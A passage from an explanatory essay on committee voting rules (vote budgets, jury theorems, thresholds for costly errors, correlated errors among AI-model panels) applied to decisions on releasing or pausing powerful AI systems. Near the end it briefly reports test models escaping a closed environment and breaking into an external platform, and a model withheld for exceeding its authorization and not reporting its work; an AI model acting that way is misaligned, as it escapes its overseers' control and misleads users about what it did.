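The last row gives the fairest comparison, because both methods face the same preferences. Simple majority captures 89% of the attainable gain there, storable votes 94% and quadratic votes 97%. None of these differences in average welfare is statistically significant.

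The methods also let minorities win some votes when this lowered total welfare. In the simulations with actual votes, welfare fell in 28% of the cases in which storable votes produced at least one minority victory, and in 36% of such cases under quadratic voting. Many people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic sample, 40% chose the single heaviest vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24%. In the storable sample, most bonus votes cast on immigration opposed the proposition, although its supporters had given it more points than its opponents had.

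These figures support vote budgets in general more than the quadratic price in particular. Casella and Sanchez find that quadratic voting works better in their data if everyone also has a regular vote on each proposition, which makes it more like storable votes. One bonus vote is much easier to explain than a table of weights, and a committee might reasonably accept a slightly smaller gain for a simpler rule.

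The survey can't show whether the methods would help people with more at stake across all four propositions, because every respondent had 100 points. Respondents also had no opportunity to organise, and the survey's simulations assume that different people's preferences are independent.

### Penalties

When a committee has only one decision to make, members cannot give up votes on other decisions to gain influence on this one. Kwiek considers a committee that instead offers more voting weight to members who accept a larger penalty, such as waiting or doing a tedious task. Only members who care enough about the decision accept the larger penalty.

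Kwiek proves that the best rule is always a weighted majority. The weights should depend on how much each member says she cares, with penalties to deter false reports, unless intensities vary too little for the penalties to be worthwhile. In that case, the committee should fix the weights in advance.

Kwiek shows that the kind of penalty matters too, since one kind can be worth using even when simple majority is better than another kind. He also finds that familiar contests such as lobbying and repeated ballots are generally inefficient, though they can still produce more welfare than simple majority.

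### Why trading votes can lower welfare

Vote trading seems to offer the same benefit as a vote budget, because members give up influence over what they care little about. But a trade between two members can harm a third, who has no say in it. Suppose three members vote on two proposals:

| Member | Proposal X | Proposal Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +3 |
| C | −4 | −4 |

Without trading, both proposals fail by two votes to one. If A agrees to vote for Y in return for B's vote for X, both pass. A and B each gain 2 overall and C loses 8, so total welfare falls by 4. If C lost only 1 from each proposal, the same trade would raise total welfare by 2.

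Under storable votes, a member who uses many votes on one proposal leaves everyone else with more influence on the other proposals. Casella points out that a vote trade provides no such compensation to members who can't find anyone to trade with.

Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, studies trades between members who don't know each other's preferences. A member offers a vote on one of two issues in return for an anonymous colleague's vote on the other. The trade often makes no difference, because the colleague may already agree with her or the extra vote may not be decisive. When a trade changes a result, it overturns a majority. Jones finds that trades usually lower the group's welfare, although they can be very valuable for some patterns of preferences.

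Selling votes for money has a similar problem. Casella and Sanchez cite a 2012 result by Casella and others showing that a competitive market for votes in a large electorate produces lower welfare than no market. A vote is valuable only if it can change the outcome, and whether it can depends on who holds the other votes, so its price doesn't reliably reflect what the decision is worth to people.

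Committee members can trade favours under any formal rules. A vote budget may reduce the temptation by giving them an open way to concentrate their influence, but they can also trade bonus votes, so the chair can't assume that a large number of votes always reflects a strong preference.

### Paying members to predict the vote

All these devices assume that members know how much they have at stake. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) considers members who can find this out only by spending time or money. Extra votes may then give more influence to someone who is confident but has not studied the proposal.

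One proposal is *majority rule with betting*. Each member predicts the margin before the vote. The committee then decides by simple majority and pays members for accurate predictions, but nobody buys or sells votes. If knowing her own stake would help a member predict how others will vote, she has a reason to learn it. In equilibrium, members keep learning until their remaining errors are unrelated, and in a large group these errors largely cancel out.

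Camara and colleagues prove that a more general version of their scheme comes close to the full-information result in its favourable equilibria. In every equilibrium, it does at least about as well as choosing the option that looked better before anyone investigated. The simple version with a majority vote needs much stronger assumptions. Its ballots still don't record how strongly members feel, so it helps more with members' lack of information than with their unequal stakes.

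The proofs also assume a large group and an organiser who can spend as much as necessary. In a committee of seven, one member's mistake can decide the vote, and prizes large enough to make everyone study the proposal could cost more than a better decision is worth.

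## When members vote on a judgement of risk, not on their own interests

So far, members have voted according to their own interests. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* by Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) instead describes a panel of doctors voting on whether a patient should have a risky operation. The doctors all want the patient to recover and agree on how bad each outcome would be, but they disagree about whether to operate because they differ on how likely the operation is to succeed.

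In a *judgement vote*, members report what they believe about a shared question. If two of them disagree, one is mistaken, whereas in an *interest vote* both can be right, since the proposal may help one and harm the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, the key condition for the theory in this section is that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote.

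Members who vote on whether something is safe are mostly judging a risk rather than voting on their own interests. If a new drug turns out to be toxic, the committee members who approved it are as unhappy as those who objected. A member who objects strongly usually thinks that the danger is likely or severe, and seldom has more to lose than her colleagues. Her strength of feeling is only weak evidence that she is right, because people can be confident and wrong.

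Two quantities take the place of strength of preference: the harm each kind of error does to everyone, and each member's reliability, or how often her judgement is correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be more reliable than its individual members. If members judge independently and each has the same probability p of being right, with p above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. With p = 0.7, a simple majority of seven members is right 87% of the time, and a majority of 21 is right 97% of the time. If p is below one half, the majority's chance of being right falls as the group grows.

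When members are equally reliable, the evidence in a vote depends only on the margin, because each vote on one side cancels one on the other. An 8–6 vote is therefore as informative as a 2–0 vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before anyone sees the votes, but only an 84.5% chance after an 8–6 split.

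Some disagreement is normal even in an excellent group. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers vote against it in about 61% of cases.

### The threshold when one error is worse

Simple majority is the natural rule when wrongly going ahead and wrongly waiting are equally harmful. Suppose instead that wrongly going ahead is c times as harmful. Before the vote, the proposal is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of n members independently judges it correctly with probability p in either case.

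If k members vote that the proposal is safe, the probability of those particular votes is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ if it really is safe, and (1 − p)ᵏpⁿ⁻ᵏ if it is not. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the proposal is safe:

(p/(1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ.

Going ahead risks a cost of c, while waiting risks a cost of 1, so the committee should go ahead only if these odds are greater than c. Taking logarithms gives

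(2k − n) ln(p/(1 − p)) > ln c.

The term 2k − n is the lead of the "safe" votes over the "unsafe" votes.

A committee of seven with c = 20 should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. If each member is right 70% of the time, a 5–2 vote for going ahead leaves a 7.3% chance of danger and a 6–1 vote leaves 1.4%, so the committee needs six votes. If each is right 90% of the time, a 4–3 vote leaves 10% and a 5–2 vote leaves 0.14%, so five votes are enough. If members are right only 60% of the time, even a unanimous vote leaves 5.5%, and the committee should wait whatever the vote.

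The interest formula gives a different answer. If opponents lose 20 times as much as supporters gain, it requires more than 6.67 votes, so all seven members must agree. When members vote on their own interests, a single opponent would lose 20, which is more than the six supporters' combined gain of 6. But when they are judging a risk, the single opponent may be mistaken, and the disagreement of six colleagues is evidence that she is.

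The difference grows with the size of the group. With 101 members, p = 0.7 and c = 20, a vote of 53 to 48 provides enough evidence to go ahead, while the interest formula requires 97 votes. The judgement formula requires a fixed lead, not a fixed share of the votes. (This depends heavily on independence, which large groups rarely have.)

The next table shows the effect of each threshold in the committee of seven when p = 0.7, c = 20 and the loss from wrongly waiting is 1.

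| Votes needed | Safe proposals rejected | Unsafe proposals passed | Average cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13% | 12.6% | 1.32 |
| 5 | 35% | 2.9% | 0.46 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.4% | 0.37 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.02% | 0.46 |
| Never go ahead | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

Even with the best threshold, the group rejects two-thirds of safe proposals. More reliable members reduce the average loss far more than a better threshold can. With p = 0.9 and a five-vote requirement, the loss falls to about 0.015.

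The committee doesn't need a precise figure for c, because with p = 0.7, six votes is the best requirement for any c between about 13 and 69. It does need to consider how common unsafe proposals are. If safe and unsafe proposals are not equally likely, c should be multiplied by the prior odds that a proposal is unsafe. When one proposal in 21 is unsafe, those odds are 1 to 20, so a c of 20 becomes 1 and simple majority is the best rule.

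*Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) derives the best qualified majority from the group's bias towards the status quo, its members' ability and its size. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) recommends estimating the prior odds from past cases with known outcomes, and setting the cost ratio separately. This stops a committee from presenting a value judgement about costs as a claim about probabilities.

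### Weighting members by reliability

If some members are more reliable than others, equal votes waste information. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush, studies people who share an objective but differ in their ability to find the right course of action. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best weight for an independent member who is right with probability pᵢ:

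wᵢ = ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)).

This is the same logarithm as in the threshold formula. With unequal members, the committee adds the weights of those who vote "safe", subtracts the weights of those who vote "unsafe", and goes ahead if the result exceeds ln c.

In Shapley and Grofman's example, two experts are each right 90% of the time and three other members are each right 60% of the time. Either expert deciding alone would be right 90% of the time, but a simple majority of all five is right only 87.7% of the time. The formula gives each expert a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41. The experts therefore decide the outcome when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it when they don't, which raises accuracy to 92.7%.

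That calculation treats both errors as equally bad. If wrongly going ahead is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the total must be greater than 3.0 to go ahead. Two experts in favour are enough even if the other three members object, since 4.39 − 1.22 = 3.18. If the experts disagree, their votes cancel and the other three can contribute at most 1.22, so each expert has a veto.

When members vote on a judgement of risk, extra votes should go to those best able to judge it, regardless of their stake in the outcome. For example, an engineer should have extra votes on whether a shared pool is structurally sound, even if she never uses it. When homeowners vote on their own interests, such as whether to renovate the pool, the extra votes should go to whoever uses it most.

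A member's reliability can also differ between safe and unsafe proposals. Suppose a cautious member approves half of safe proposals and 5% of unsafe ones. Her approval multiplies the odds of safety by 10, but her objection only divides them by 1.9, because she also objects to half of the safe proposals. A member who objects to everything provides no evidence. To estimate these rates, the committee needs a record of past judgements with known outcomes, which it may not have for rare disasters.

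### Why members may vote against their own evidence

Requiring unanimity can make members ignore their own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, show this for juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if every other juror votes to convict. If they all do, their votes are strong evidence of guilt, so she may vote to convict even if her own evidence suggests the defendant is innocent. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

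The same reasoning applies to the committee of seven with p = 0.7 and c = 20 if it requires all seven votes to go ahead. Suppose one member's evidence suggests danger. Her vote matters only if the other six vote "safe". If they vote honestly, their votes give odds of 161 to 1 in favour of safety, and her evidence reduces these only to 69 to 1. That is still well above 20, so she should vote to go ahead.

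If everyone reasons this way, "safe" votes become weaker evidence, so members don't always ignore signs of danger. In the equilibrium where all members use the same strategy, each votes to go ahead about 13% of the time when her own evidence suggests danger. Unsafe proposals then pass six times as often as under honest voting, though only 0.13% of the time, and 88% of safe proposals fail. Expanding the committee to 20 raises the share of safe proposals that fail to about 92% and barely changes how often unsafe ones pass. A 12-vote requirement with honest voting would pass 89% of safe proposals and 0.5% of unsafe ones, and the average loss from wrong decisions would be less than a quarter as large.

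With the right threshold, members have no reason to misreport their evidence. If a committee of seven requires six votes to go ahead, a member's vote changes the result only when exactly five of the other six vote "safe", which puts the odds of safety at about 30 to 1. Her own evidence lowers the odds to 13 to 1 if it points to danger, so she votes to wait, and raises them to 69 to 1 if it points to safety, so she votes to go ahead. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks proved in 1996 that, for equally reliable members in general, honest voting is rational exactly when the threshold is the best one.

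This result only partly carries over to members with unequal reliability. In an example from *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2007), one member of three is always right and the other two are each right two-thirds of the time. Honest majority voting is right in eight cases out of nine. If the two weaker members agree to cast opposite votes regardless of their evidence, the expert always decides and the committee is never wrong. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that the best threshold is nevertheless the same whether members vote honestly, strategically or in a mixture of the two. A designer therefore doesn't have to predict how strategically members will vote, as long as each member's evidence simply points one way or the other.

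Experiments suggest that people do vote strategically. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) reports that under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence. The model of strategic voting predicted individual votes well but was less accurate for group decisions.

Discussion can remove much of the problem of strategic voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) considers juries whose members can communicate in a limited way, or whose disagreement can end in a mistrial. In either case, honest voting can be an equilibrium, and unanimity then performs better than any other rule. Strategic voting is therefore a serious objection to unanimity when members vote separately and in secret, but a much weaker one when they share their evidence first.

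### When members make the same mistakes

Neither discussion nor a secret ballot protects against mistakes that members share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, people who never influence each other can still make the same errors because they have read the same misleading report or learned the same flawed method. The article therefore rejects Condorcet's conclusion that a huge group is infallible.

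Even a small shared blind spot can make a voting threshold worse than rejecting every proposal. Suppose that for 2% of unsafe proposals, nobody on the committee can see the danger, while each member's overall reliability is still 0.7. Under the six-vote rule, the average loss rises from 0.37 to 0.56, compared with 0.50 for rejecting everything. No other threshold does better than 0.50.

Errors overlap strongly on panels of AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors overlapped so much that the panel was only as informative as 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time,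 compared with 99.99% if they had been independent. A 9.1% chance of error after a unanimous vote would be too high for a committee with c = 20.

Li and Hai study how shared errors affect the best threshold. They gave 28 language models four kinds of proposal to approve or reject: factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, for a total of 174,384 votes. Li and Hai used half the items to estimate each model's error rates and how often models made the same errors, and the other half to test thresholds for committees of three to nine. They varied c, adjusted for how common bad proposals are, from 0.25 to 4.

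Asking the same model again added almost nothing, because its errors were nearly identical each time. Different models also shared many errors. Li and Hai modelled the underlying judgements and estimated that the average correlation between open-weight models from different families was about 0.58 for good proposals and 0.60 for bad ones.

The table shows the average loss, which combines good proposals rejected and bad proposals accepted, weighted by their costs:

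| How the committee sets its threshold | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Allows for error costs, assumes independent errors | 52.50 |
| Allows for error costs and shared errors | 50.77 |

Allowing for both error costs and correlations reduced the loss by 15.7%, and error costs alone accounted for about four-fifths of that reduction. A committee should therefore get its cost ratio right before measuring correlations. But the highest ratio in the study was 4. At much higher ratios, where wrongly going ahead is by far the worse error, a rare shared blind spot can matter much more, as in the 2% example.

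The best threshold can move in either direction, depending on which proposals members misjudge together. With seven members and p = 0.7 again, four votes are enough when c is below about 2.3 if errors are independent. If all members instead miss the danger in the same 10% of unsafe proposals, but each is still right 70% of the time overall, they must be more accurate on the other unsafe proposals. A narrow majority is then better evidence of safety, and four votes are enough for c up to about 6. If they all raise a false alarm over the same 10% of safe proposals instead, four votes are enough only for c up to about 1.3.

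Shared errors on bad proposals can also make unanimity weaker evidence than a divided vote. Suppose nine members each approve 75% of good proposals independently, but all miss the fault in 10% of bad proposals and rarely approve the rest. All nine approve about 7.5% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, so a bad proposal is slightly more likely to win unanimous approval. An 8–1 vote in favour is overwhelming evidence that a proposal is good. Li and Hai find a milder version of this effect in their theoretical model. The average correlations they measured for good and bad proposals were very similar, so the effect is probably a problem for particular committees rather than most. A unanimous committee should still check whether its members all relied on the same test.

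### Votes that mix judgement and interest

Real votes on safety often include some self-interest. A member whose bonus depends on a launch may vote "safe" whatever the evidence. Jonathan Wolff's *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994) shows how mixed motives can make a result misleading. In his example, retold in Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024), option A benefits 40% of voters, and only 20% of all voters think it serves the common good. If the 40% vote for their own interest and the other 60% vote for the common good, A gets 40% from the first group and 12% (a fifth of 60%) from the second. It wins with 52%, even though most voters don't benefit from it and most don't think it serves the common good.

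When the committee knows which members have an interest in approval, it can discount their "safe" votes. If three of seven members would vote to go ahead regardless, a 5–2 vote to go ahead is a 2–2 tie among the other four members, whose votes carry information.

A committee that doesn't know which members vote out of self-interest can still allow for them. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of voting "safe" out of self-interest and otherwise votes on her evidence, with p = 0.7. She then votes "safe" on 79% of safe proposals and 51% of unsafe ones. Each "safe" vote multiplies the odds of safety by 1.55, down from 2.33, while an objection counts as much as before. A 6–1 vote now gives odds of about 6 to 1, and a unanimous vote gives 21 to 1. With c = 20, the committee should require all seven votes instead of six.

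Mixed votes are harder to interpret when members don't know how far their interests conflict. *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Odora, 2024) models elections in which voters would agree on the right option in some circumstances but not in others, and nobody knows for certain which circumstances apply.

Members with no personal interest can also vote differently because they have different values. Suppose two members both see a 5% chance of disaster. One thinks wrongly going ahead is 5 times as bad as wrongly waiting, so she accepts any risk below 17% and votes for the proposal. The other thinks it is 50 times as bad, so he accepts only risks below 2% and votes against. They agree about the facts, so more evidence about the proposal may not resolve their disagreement.

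A committee can avoid this confusion by asking separately how likely serious harm is and how many times worse it is to go ahead wrongly than to wait wrongly (c). It can settle c before any particular proposal comes up, then compare its estimate of the risk with 1/(1 + c).

Asking members for probabilities also keeps information that a yes/no vote loses. With c = 20, suppose five members put the chance of harm at 3% and two put it at 15%. They would vote 5–2 to go ahead, but their average estimate is 6.4%, which is above the 4.8% limit and favours waiting.

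Averaging suits members who have seen much the same evidence. If two members start at even odds and separate evidence leads each to a 10% estimate, their combined evidence implies a risk of only about 1.2%. If they read the same report, the right figure is still 10%. The committee needs to ask what each estimate is based on.

Voting on separate questions can also give a different answer from a direct vote on whether to go ahead. Suppose one of three members thinks that the risk is below 5% and that a 5% risk is acceptable. Another accepts only the first claim, and the last accepts only the second claim. Each claim has a 2–1 majority, but only one member would vote to go ahead. Philip Pettit discussed this *discursive dilemma* in a 2001 article (abstract on PhilArchive). The committee should decide in advance whether to follow the answers to the separate questions or the direct vote.

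A self-interested member can still report a false probability, just as she might exaggerate the strength of her preference. But a probability is easier to check. If she says there is a 1% chance of failure on each of 100 similar proposals and 12 of them fail, her colleagues have good reason to give her next estimate less weight.

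## Choosing a voting rule for releasing or pausing a powerful AI system

Companies that develop powerful AI systems already have people with the authority to hold back a release. Little is known about whether those people vote, or how.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI (2025) says that its cross-functional Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative then decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can intervene.

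The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state and OpenAI signed when the company restructured, describes the committee's powers. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. It also has "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. On these questions, its members may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

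The memorandum specifies no quorum or required number of votes. A written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 and a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company define the committee's authority in more detail. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that monitors the restructuring, has called on OpenAI to release the consent and the relevant wording of the contract. Until OpenAI does, outsiders can't tell whether either document includes a voting rule.

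OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members of the committee: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and its chair; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Inside Philanthropy still listed D'Angelo and Nakasone in August 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation announced in September that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would join. If Seligman is still a member and nobody else has joined, the committee now has five members.

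In November 2025, Kolter declined to say whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever held back a release, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions or requests for data had delayed a model many other times. Kolter said there had been no pushback, but Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers.

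### Who can stop a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's rules for choosing its board are unusually detailed, but they don't specify who decides on a release. Five trustees with no financial stake in the company run its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the other three directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use that block, so four of them can direct it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

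The trust doesn't run the company from day to day and has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its public share sale in November 2026 doesn't make clear who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

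The board does have a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If they vote on releases, simple majority and unanimity are the same rule, because both require two votes. When they disagree, the result is whatever happens if the committee takes no action.

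In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what work it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports Jain's view that staying within scope trades off against persisting with difficult tasks, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company is known to have put its decision to a vote.

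### Interests, judgements and people outside the room

Suppose a company gives a committee of five the final say over releasing a new system. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The company should first ask whether members will vote according to their own interests or their judgement of risk. OpenAI's committee has a legal duty to judge risk, but its members may still gain from a release. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the for-profit company. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

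Start with members who report only their own interests. Each gains 1 or loses 1 from the release, so three votes would be enough if nobody else were affected. But the release also affects people who have no vote. If outsiders expect to lose X in total, the usual threshold formula gains one term, and the committee should release the system when

k > (nL + X)/(G + L).

With five members and gains and losses of 1, this gives:

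| Outsiders' expected total | Total welfare after a 3–2 vote to release | After 4–1 | After 5–0 | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 2 | +3 | +5 | +7 | 2 |
| Zero | +1 | +3 | +5 | 3 |
| Loss of 2 | −1 | +1 | +3 | 4 |
| Loss of 4 | −3 | −1 | +1 | 5 |
| Loss of 6 | −5 | −3 | −1 | Not even 5 |

A powerful AI system can affect millions of people, so outsiders' combined stakes will usually be much larger than the committee members' own. If outsiders expect to lose 1,000, whether the members gain 5 or lose 5 barely changes total welfare. The committee should release the system if outsiders expect to gain 1,000, even if all five members would personally lose.

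The votes are still useful if they provide evidence about what will happen to everyone else. For a powerful system, the company should therefore ask members to judge this, and choose members with as little personal stake as possible. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, which removes one source of bias.

### What happens if the committee does nothing

The public descriptions of OpenAI's process suggest two different answers to whether release or pause is the default. A release goes ahead unless the committee stops it if the chief executive decides and the committee can intervene, but it waits for the committee's agreement if the committee must approve it.

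When all n members vote, requiring h votes to halt a release is the same as requiring n − h + 1 votes to approve it. In a committee of five, if halting takes three votes, a release also needs three supporters. If halting takes four votes, two supporters are enough for a release. Requiring a supermajority to halt therefore makes a risky release easier than requiring a simple majority would.

Absences can also affect the outcome. Suppose two members miss the meeting and the other three vote 2–1 against release. The system stays unreleased if the rule requires three votes to approve, but it is released if the rule requires three votes to halt.

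Defaults also matter before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later. It isn't known whether the Safety and Security Committee took part in these decisions. A committee that votes only on releases may have no say over dangerous tests, so the company should also decide who can stop a test and whether it continues while they decide.

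### Comparing a wrong release with a wrong delay

For a judgement vote, the threshold depends on c, the harm from wrongly releasing a system divided by the harm from wrongly waiting. The harm from wrongly waiting depends on how long the wait lasts. Suppose releasing a dangerous system would do 100 units of harm, while holding back a safe one would deprive the public of 5 units of benefit a month. If the alternative to release is a one-month pause that would resolve the doubt, c is 20. If it is a one-year pause, c is about 1.7.

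A short pause therefore justifies a higher bar for release than a long one. But twelve one-month pauses delay release as long as a single one-year pause, even if each seems minor when the committee votes on it, so members should set the bar according to the total delay they expect.

Delay can cause substantial losses. Users go without a better tool, and a less careful competitor may supply one instead. Investors also lose money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. A utilitarian should count the investors' loss, but has no reason to give it more weight than an equal loss to anyone else.

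### Simple majority, four votes or a veto

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of the five members independently judges it correctly 70% of the time. The table compares three voting rules with a policy of never releasing. A wrong delay causes a loss of 1 and a wrong release causes a loss of c. The last four columns show the average loss per system.

| Votes needed to release | Safe systems released | Unsafe systems released | c = 1 | c = 5 | c = 20 | c = 100 |
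|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (simple majority) | 84% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 1.71 | 8.24 |
| 4 | 53% | 3.1% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.77 |
| 5 (any member can veto) | 17% | 0.24% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Never release | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Simple majority is the best rule when c is between about 0.4 and 2.3. It suits decisions the company can easily reverse, such as giving a few testers access for a week. It also prevents one or two very cautious members from blocking everything. However, a single biased member can do a lot of damage. If one of the five always votes to release, the share of unsafe systems that are released rises from 16% to 35%.

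A four-vote requirement is best when c is between 2.3 and about 13. With the same biased member, it lets through 8% of unsafe systems. A member who objects to every release can't block one alone, but can if one colleague also objects.

A single-member veto is best when c is between about 13 and 69. It protects the public when only one member has noticed a fault, but the committee rejects 83% of safe systems. A veto also puts intense pressure on whoever uses it, and it gives the company a reason to appoint people who are unlikely to use it. As with unanimous juries, members who don't share their evidence before the vote may vote to release even when that evidence suggests the system is unsafe.

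When c is above 69, the committee should not release the system based on these votes, even if they are unanimous. This is probably the most important result for a system that could cause a catastrophe. The company then needs better evidence, and changing the threshold is no substitute for it.

Voting rules work considerably better when members are better informed. If each member is right 90% of the time, a four-vote rule releases 92% of safe systems and only 0.05% of unsafe ones. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's committee consists of part-time board members, and reports finding no public evidence that the nonprofit has dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Giving the committee more staff could improve safety more than requiring another vote.

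Some committee members should also get their information directly from outside evaluators or from the staff who ran the tests. OpenAI's leaders brief its committee on safety evaluations, so a gap in the briefing could mislead every member at once. If all five members of the invented committee miss the danger in the same 2% of unsafe systems, a unanimous vote gives odds of only about 8 to 1 that a system is safe, down from 69 to 1. Even giving every member a veto is then not enough when c is 20.

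For a serious but limited risk, the best rule for this committee is probably to require four votes and let any member delay the decision once. A member who suspects a fault would have perhaps a month to investigate it and show colleagues the evidence. Kolter's testimony suggests that requests for information already work a little like this at OpenAI. The company should limit the right to one use for each system, because a member who could keep delaying would have a veto.

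The same standard would let two members pause a system already in use, because only three would still support it. Evidence from use may change the estimated risk, and a sudden withdrawal can harm people who depend on the system. A temporary pause, followed by a full vote, limits that harm.

If members can't estimate either their own reliability or the chance of harm, they can fall back on minimax regret, using limits on how much the release could help or hurt.

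### When a rejected release comes back

A committee can vote again on a system it has rejected, but it may be unable to recall one it has released. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone may have a copy. Supporters of release therefore need to win only one vote, which gives them an advantage when votes are repeated.

If a proposal has a 10% chance of approval each month, and each vote is independent of the last, its chance of approval within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. If members look at the same evidence and never change their minds, another vote will have the same result. New mistakes, new members and growing pressure make a different result more likely.

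The four-vote rule in the previous example has a 3.1% chance of releasing an unsafe system in a single vote. If the group votes every month and members' mistakes are independent from one vote to the next, the chance of releasing the system within a year is 31%, so a threshold strict enough for a single vote may be far too lenient when the vote is repeated.

The next table compares some remedies for a proposal with a 10% chance of approval in an ordinary vote:

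| Procedure | Chance of approval within a year |
|---|---|
| A vote every month | 72% |
| A vote every three months | 34% |
| Monthly votes, with a higher bar that cuts the chance to 1% after the first | 19% |
| Monthly votes, with two approvals in a row needed | 10% |

A waiting period only slows the process down. With a vote every three months, the chance of approval reaches 72% after three years. The waiting period is still worth having if the developer uses it to find and fix problems.

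Requiring a larger majority in repeat votes can work well. Suppose the committee of five requires four votes to release a system the first time and all five in any later vote. Over a year of monthly votes with fresh evidence, it would release 94% of safe systems and only 5.6% of unsafe ones. Each vote can add information, so reconsidering a system is reasonable as long as the committee takes the earlier votes into account.

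Suppose the committee rejects a system by 3–2 eleven times and then approves it by 4–1. Members have now cast 34 votes against release and 26 for it. If each of these 60 votes reflected new, independent evidence about the same system, the odds would be almost 900 to 1 that it was unsafe, despite the final approval.

If the developer has fixed the fault, the old votes concern a different system and should count for much less. The committee should therefore agree to another vote only after a real change to the system or important new evidence. For a release that nobody can undo, it should also require a second approval some weeks after the first. This delays every safe release too, but it gives members a chance to catch a mistake they made in the first vote.

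### Vote budgets for routine releases

A company that releases many small updates could give committee members a vote budget. For example, if the committee reviews ten updates a year, each member could mark two for an extra week of testing. Because members could not mark every update, they would choose the ones that worry them most.

This works because the updates are numerous and broadly similar, unlike a decision about a system that could cause a disaster. A member who had used up her budget on minor updates would have little influence on that decision, while a colleague who had saved votes could outvote several others. Members who expected such a decision could also save their votes for it, which would make the budget less useful for ordinary decisions.

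A vote budget also gives more weight to people who feel strongly, but strength of feeling is a poor guide to who has the best evidence. Grave safety decisions should therefore be made outside the budget, using a threshold that the company sets in advance.

### Several developers deciding separately

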